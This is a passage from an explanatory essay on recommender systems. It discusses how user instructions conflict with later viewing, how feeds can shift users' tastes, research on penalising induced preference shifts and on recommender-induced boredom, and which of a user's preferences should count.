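People may have asked for what they aspired to watch. The system also has less data on a newly added interest, so it may have picked worse videos on the right subject. The comparison wasn't randomised, so it can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a ranking formula that gives enough weight to viewing time would gradually push the requested videos back down.

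### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

Suppose Ben tells his feed to stop showing gossip, and then watches the gossip videos that still appear. His viewing record doesn't show whether he has changed his mind or is doing what he wanted the instruction to prevent.

If the platform treats the instruction as one more signal, behaviour will eventually outweigh it. For example, the instruction might divide the estimated odds that Ben wants gossip by 20, while each gossip video he watches multiplies them by 1.5. After eight videos, the odds would be higher than before he gave the instruction. People with poor self-control, who have the most use for such instructions, would lose the benefit fastest.

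CLEAR's rule, that an edit stands until the user changes it, avoids this. But someone whose taste has changed may have forgotten the setting, and a filter that works well leaves the system with little evidence of the change. A third approach is to let instructions expire. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* describes a feature on Threads, another of Meta's social networks, in which a request lasts for three days. This suits someone following a sports tournament better than someone trying to break a habit.

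Trattner argues that users should be able to choose between seeing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice. In his example, someone spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend might have it. The friend turns out to be well, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness. If the user asks for less, the platform could adapt to their later behaviour, but a pause should last for its stated time even if the user reads a related article. He also wants platforms to explain what they will show instead.

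These rules would prevent an instruction from losing its effect without the user's knowledge. But they require users to know in advance how long they want it to last, and they don't help people who never open the settings. A platform that notices a conflict could also ask, "You asked for less gossip. Is that still right?" Ben's deliberate part can answer that, provided the app doesn't ask during a gossip video. Nobody seems to have published a test of which approach leaves users better off.

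### Tastes that move with the feed

The feedback loops described earlier distort the data even if users' tastes never change. A recommender can also make its own predictions come true if its recommendations change those tastes.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, study a recommender designed for users with fixed tastes, but whose users' tastes move towards whatever it shows them. They replace the random sequence of recommendations and responses with equations for its average path and find where that path leads. Under some conditions, the system still learns what the population prefers. But the more it exploits its current estimates instead of exploring, the more it can polarise its users.

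In a simplified model, a user's taste lies on a scale from −1 (only comedy) to +1 (only drama), and each recommendation moves it a tenth of the way towards what the user has just seen. A user who starts at 0.1 has almost no preference, but if the system shows them only drama, their taste reaches 0.69 after ten recommendations and 0.89 after twenty. A user who starts at −0.1 and sees only comedy ends up equally far in the other direction. If the system instead showed each user's slightly preferred genre 60% of the time, their tastes would settle on average at 0.2 and −0.2. When each user sees only one genre, the recommender's prediction that one likes drama and the other comedy becomes more accurate with every step, because its recommendations are causing the difference.

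In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that designers should estimate how a recommender will change users' preferences before they release it. They warn that training a recommender for long-term results directly rewards it for making users easier to satisfy. They train a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences develop under different recommendations. Designers can then run a proposed recommender on the model and compare the predicted shift with one they consider safe, such as the shift that would have happened without the system's interference. They can also train the recommender with a penalty for departing from the safe shift.

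Suppose a user's taste for outrage, on a scale from 0 to 1, would drift from 0.30 to 0.35 by itself. One recommender would raise it to 0.60 and earn 100 units of engagement, and another would raise it to 0.40 and earn 95. If the designer subtracts 50 units of engagement per unit of shift beyond 0.35, the recommenders score 87.5 and 92.5, so the designer picks the second.

In simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulating users and still attracted engagement. On a real platform, the model would have to infer preferences from behaviour, which is ambiguous for the reasons given earlier. The safe shift is also hard to estimate, since hardly anyone's tastes develop without some recommender's influence. The penalty applies equally to shifts the user would welcome, such as learning to enjoy opera.

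### Accurate and boring

People can also tire of a style after repeated exposure. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, describes a model that Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*. In the model, people enjoy a style more as they get used to it, until it becomes too familiar and they enjoy it less. A recommender that pursues immediate engagement can drop new styles before people have learned to like them and keep promoting old favourites after people have begun to tire of them.

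Suppose a listener's enjoyment of a genre is 2 the first time they hear it, then 4, 5 and 4, and 3 every time after that. The listener has heard jazz twice and has never heard folk. The system predicts enjoyment perfectly and always plays whichever genre the listener will enjoy more at that moment.

| Play | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | Jazz, 5 | Jazz, 4 | Jazz, 3 | Jazz, 3 | Jazz, 3 | Jazz, 3 | 21 |
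| One mistake, on play 4 | Jazz, 5 | Jazz, 4 | Jazz, 3 | Folk, 2 | Folk, 4 | Folk, 5 | 23 |

Without the mistake, the listener would never hear folk, because a first hearing is always worth less than another jazz track. The system's predictions would be right every time, and the listener would stay bored. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the system's choices produce the evidence that supports them.

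In Knight's simulations, a moderate amount of error sometimes made consumers better off, while too much made them worse off. Deliberately recommending folk music would have the same effect as recommending it by mistake, so the model supports exploration and judging a recommender over months. In an essay on the model, *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight asks whether a modern algorithm would have treated hip-hop any better than the gatekeepers who ignored it for years. The model is purely theoretical, and the size of the effect on real services is unknown. Knight proposes testing it by comparing algorithmic playlists with human-curated ones and tracking how listeners' responses change with exposure.

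### Whose preferences count?

If a user's tastes change, what an item is worth to them depends on which tastes are used to judge it. For example, a user could spend a year with any one of three feeds. The table shows what each feed is worth by the user's tastes at the start, and by the tastes they would have after a year with it.

| Feed | By tastes at the start | By tastes after a year |
|---|---|---|
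| Local news | 3 | 3 |
| Outrage | 1 | 4 |
| History lectures | 2 | 5 |

Local news is the best of the three options when judged by the user's initial tastes, under which the other two are a loss, but it is the worst when judged by the user's later tastes. More data on this user's behaviour would not show which tastes to judge by, because both columns are already correct.

Judging results by a person's initial tastes has the advantage that the system didn't influence those tastes, so a platform can't improve its results by changing people. But this rule also counts the history lectures, and anything else that takes time to appreciate, as a loss, and it becomes a less useful guide as the person's tastes change.

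Judging each item by the user's tastes when they see it respects the person they are now. It is also the easiest rule to apply, since current feedback reflects current tastes. But, as Carroll and colleagues describe, it rewards a platform for giving people tastes that are easy to satisfy.

Others would rely on the user's judgment after their tastes have changed, because only someone who has learned to enjoy history lectures knows what they are worth. This makes sense for education and acquired tastes. But the feed has also influenced the tastes that users judge it by, so someone who has seen a year of outrage-provoking posts may be content with them.

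A compromise is to accept a change in a user's tastes only if the user would endorse it both beforehand and afterwards. This test separates a feed that teaches users to enjoy history, which many people would like, from one that makes them angrier, which few would choose. The two can't be separated from the numbers alone. However, the test requires people to judge a change they haven't experienced, and it rules out changes they would welcome afterwards but wouldn't have endorsed beforehand.

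One can also judge a change in taste by how it came about instead of where it led. On this view, a change is acceptable if the user understood what was happening and could easily have refused, or if it stays close to what would have happened anyway. Lankireddy and colleagues cite work by Franklin and others that classifies preference changes and discusses which kinds are permissible. Judging the process avoids ranking a person's earlier and later tastes, but it may allow a harmful change that the user accepted freely.

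Platforms already choose between these answers when they decide whether a user's later clicks can override an instruction. Keeping the instruction until the user revokes it favors the preferences they had when they wrote it, while letting clicks override it favors the preferences they have when they click. If Ben comes to love gossip after a year of watching it against his own instructions, the feed served him badly by the first standard and well by the second.
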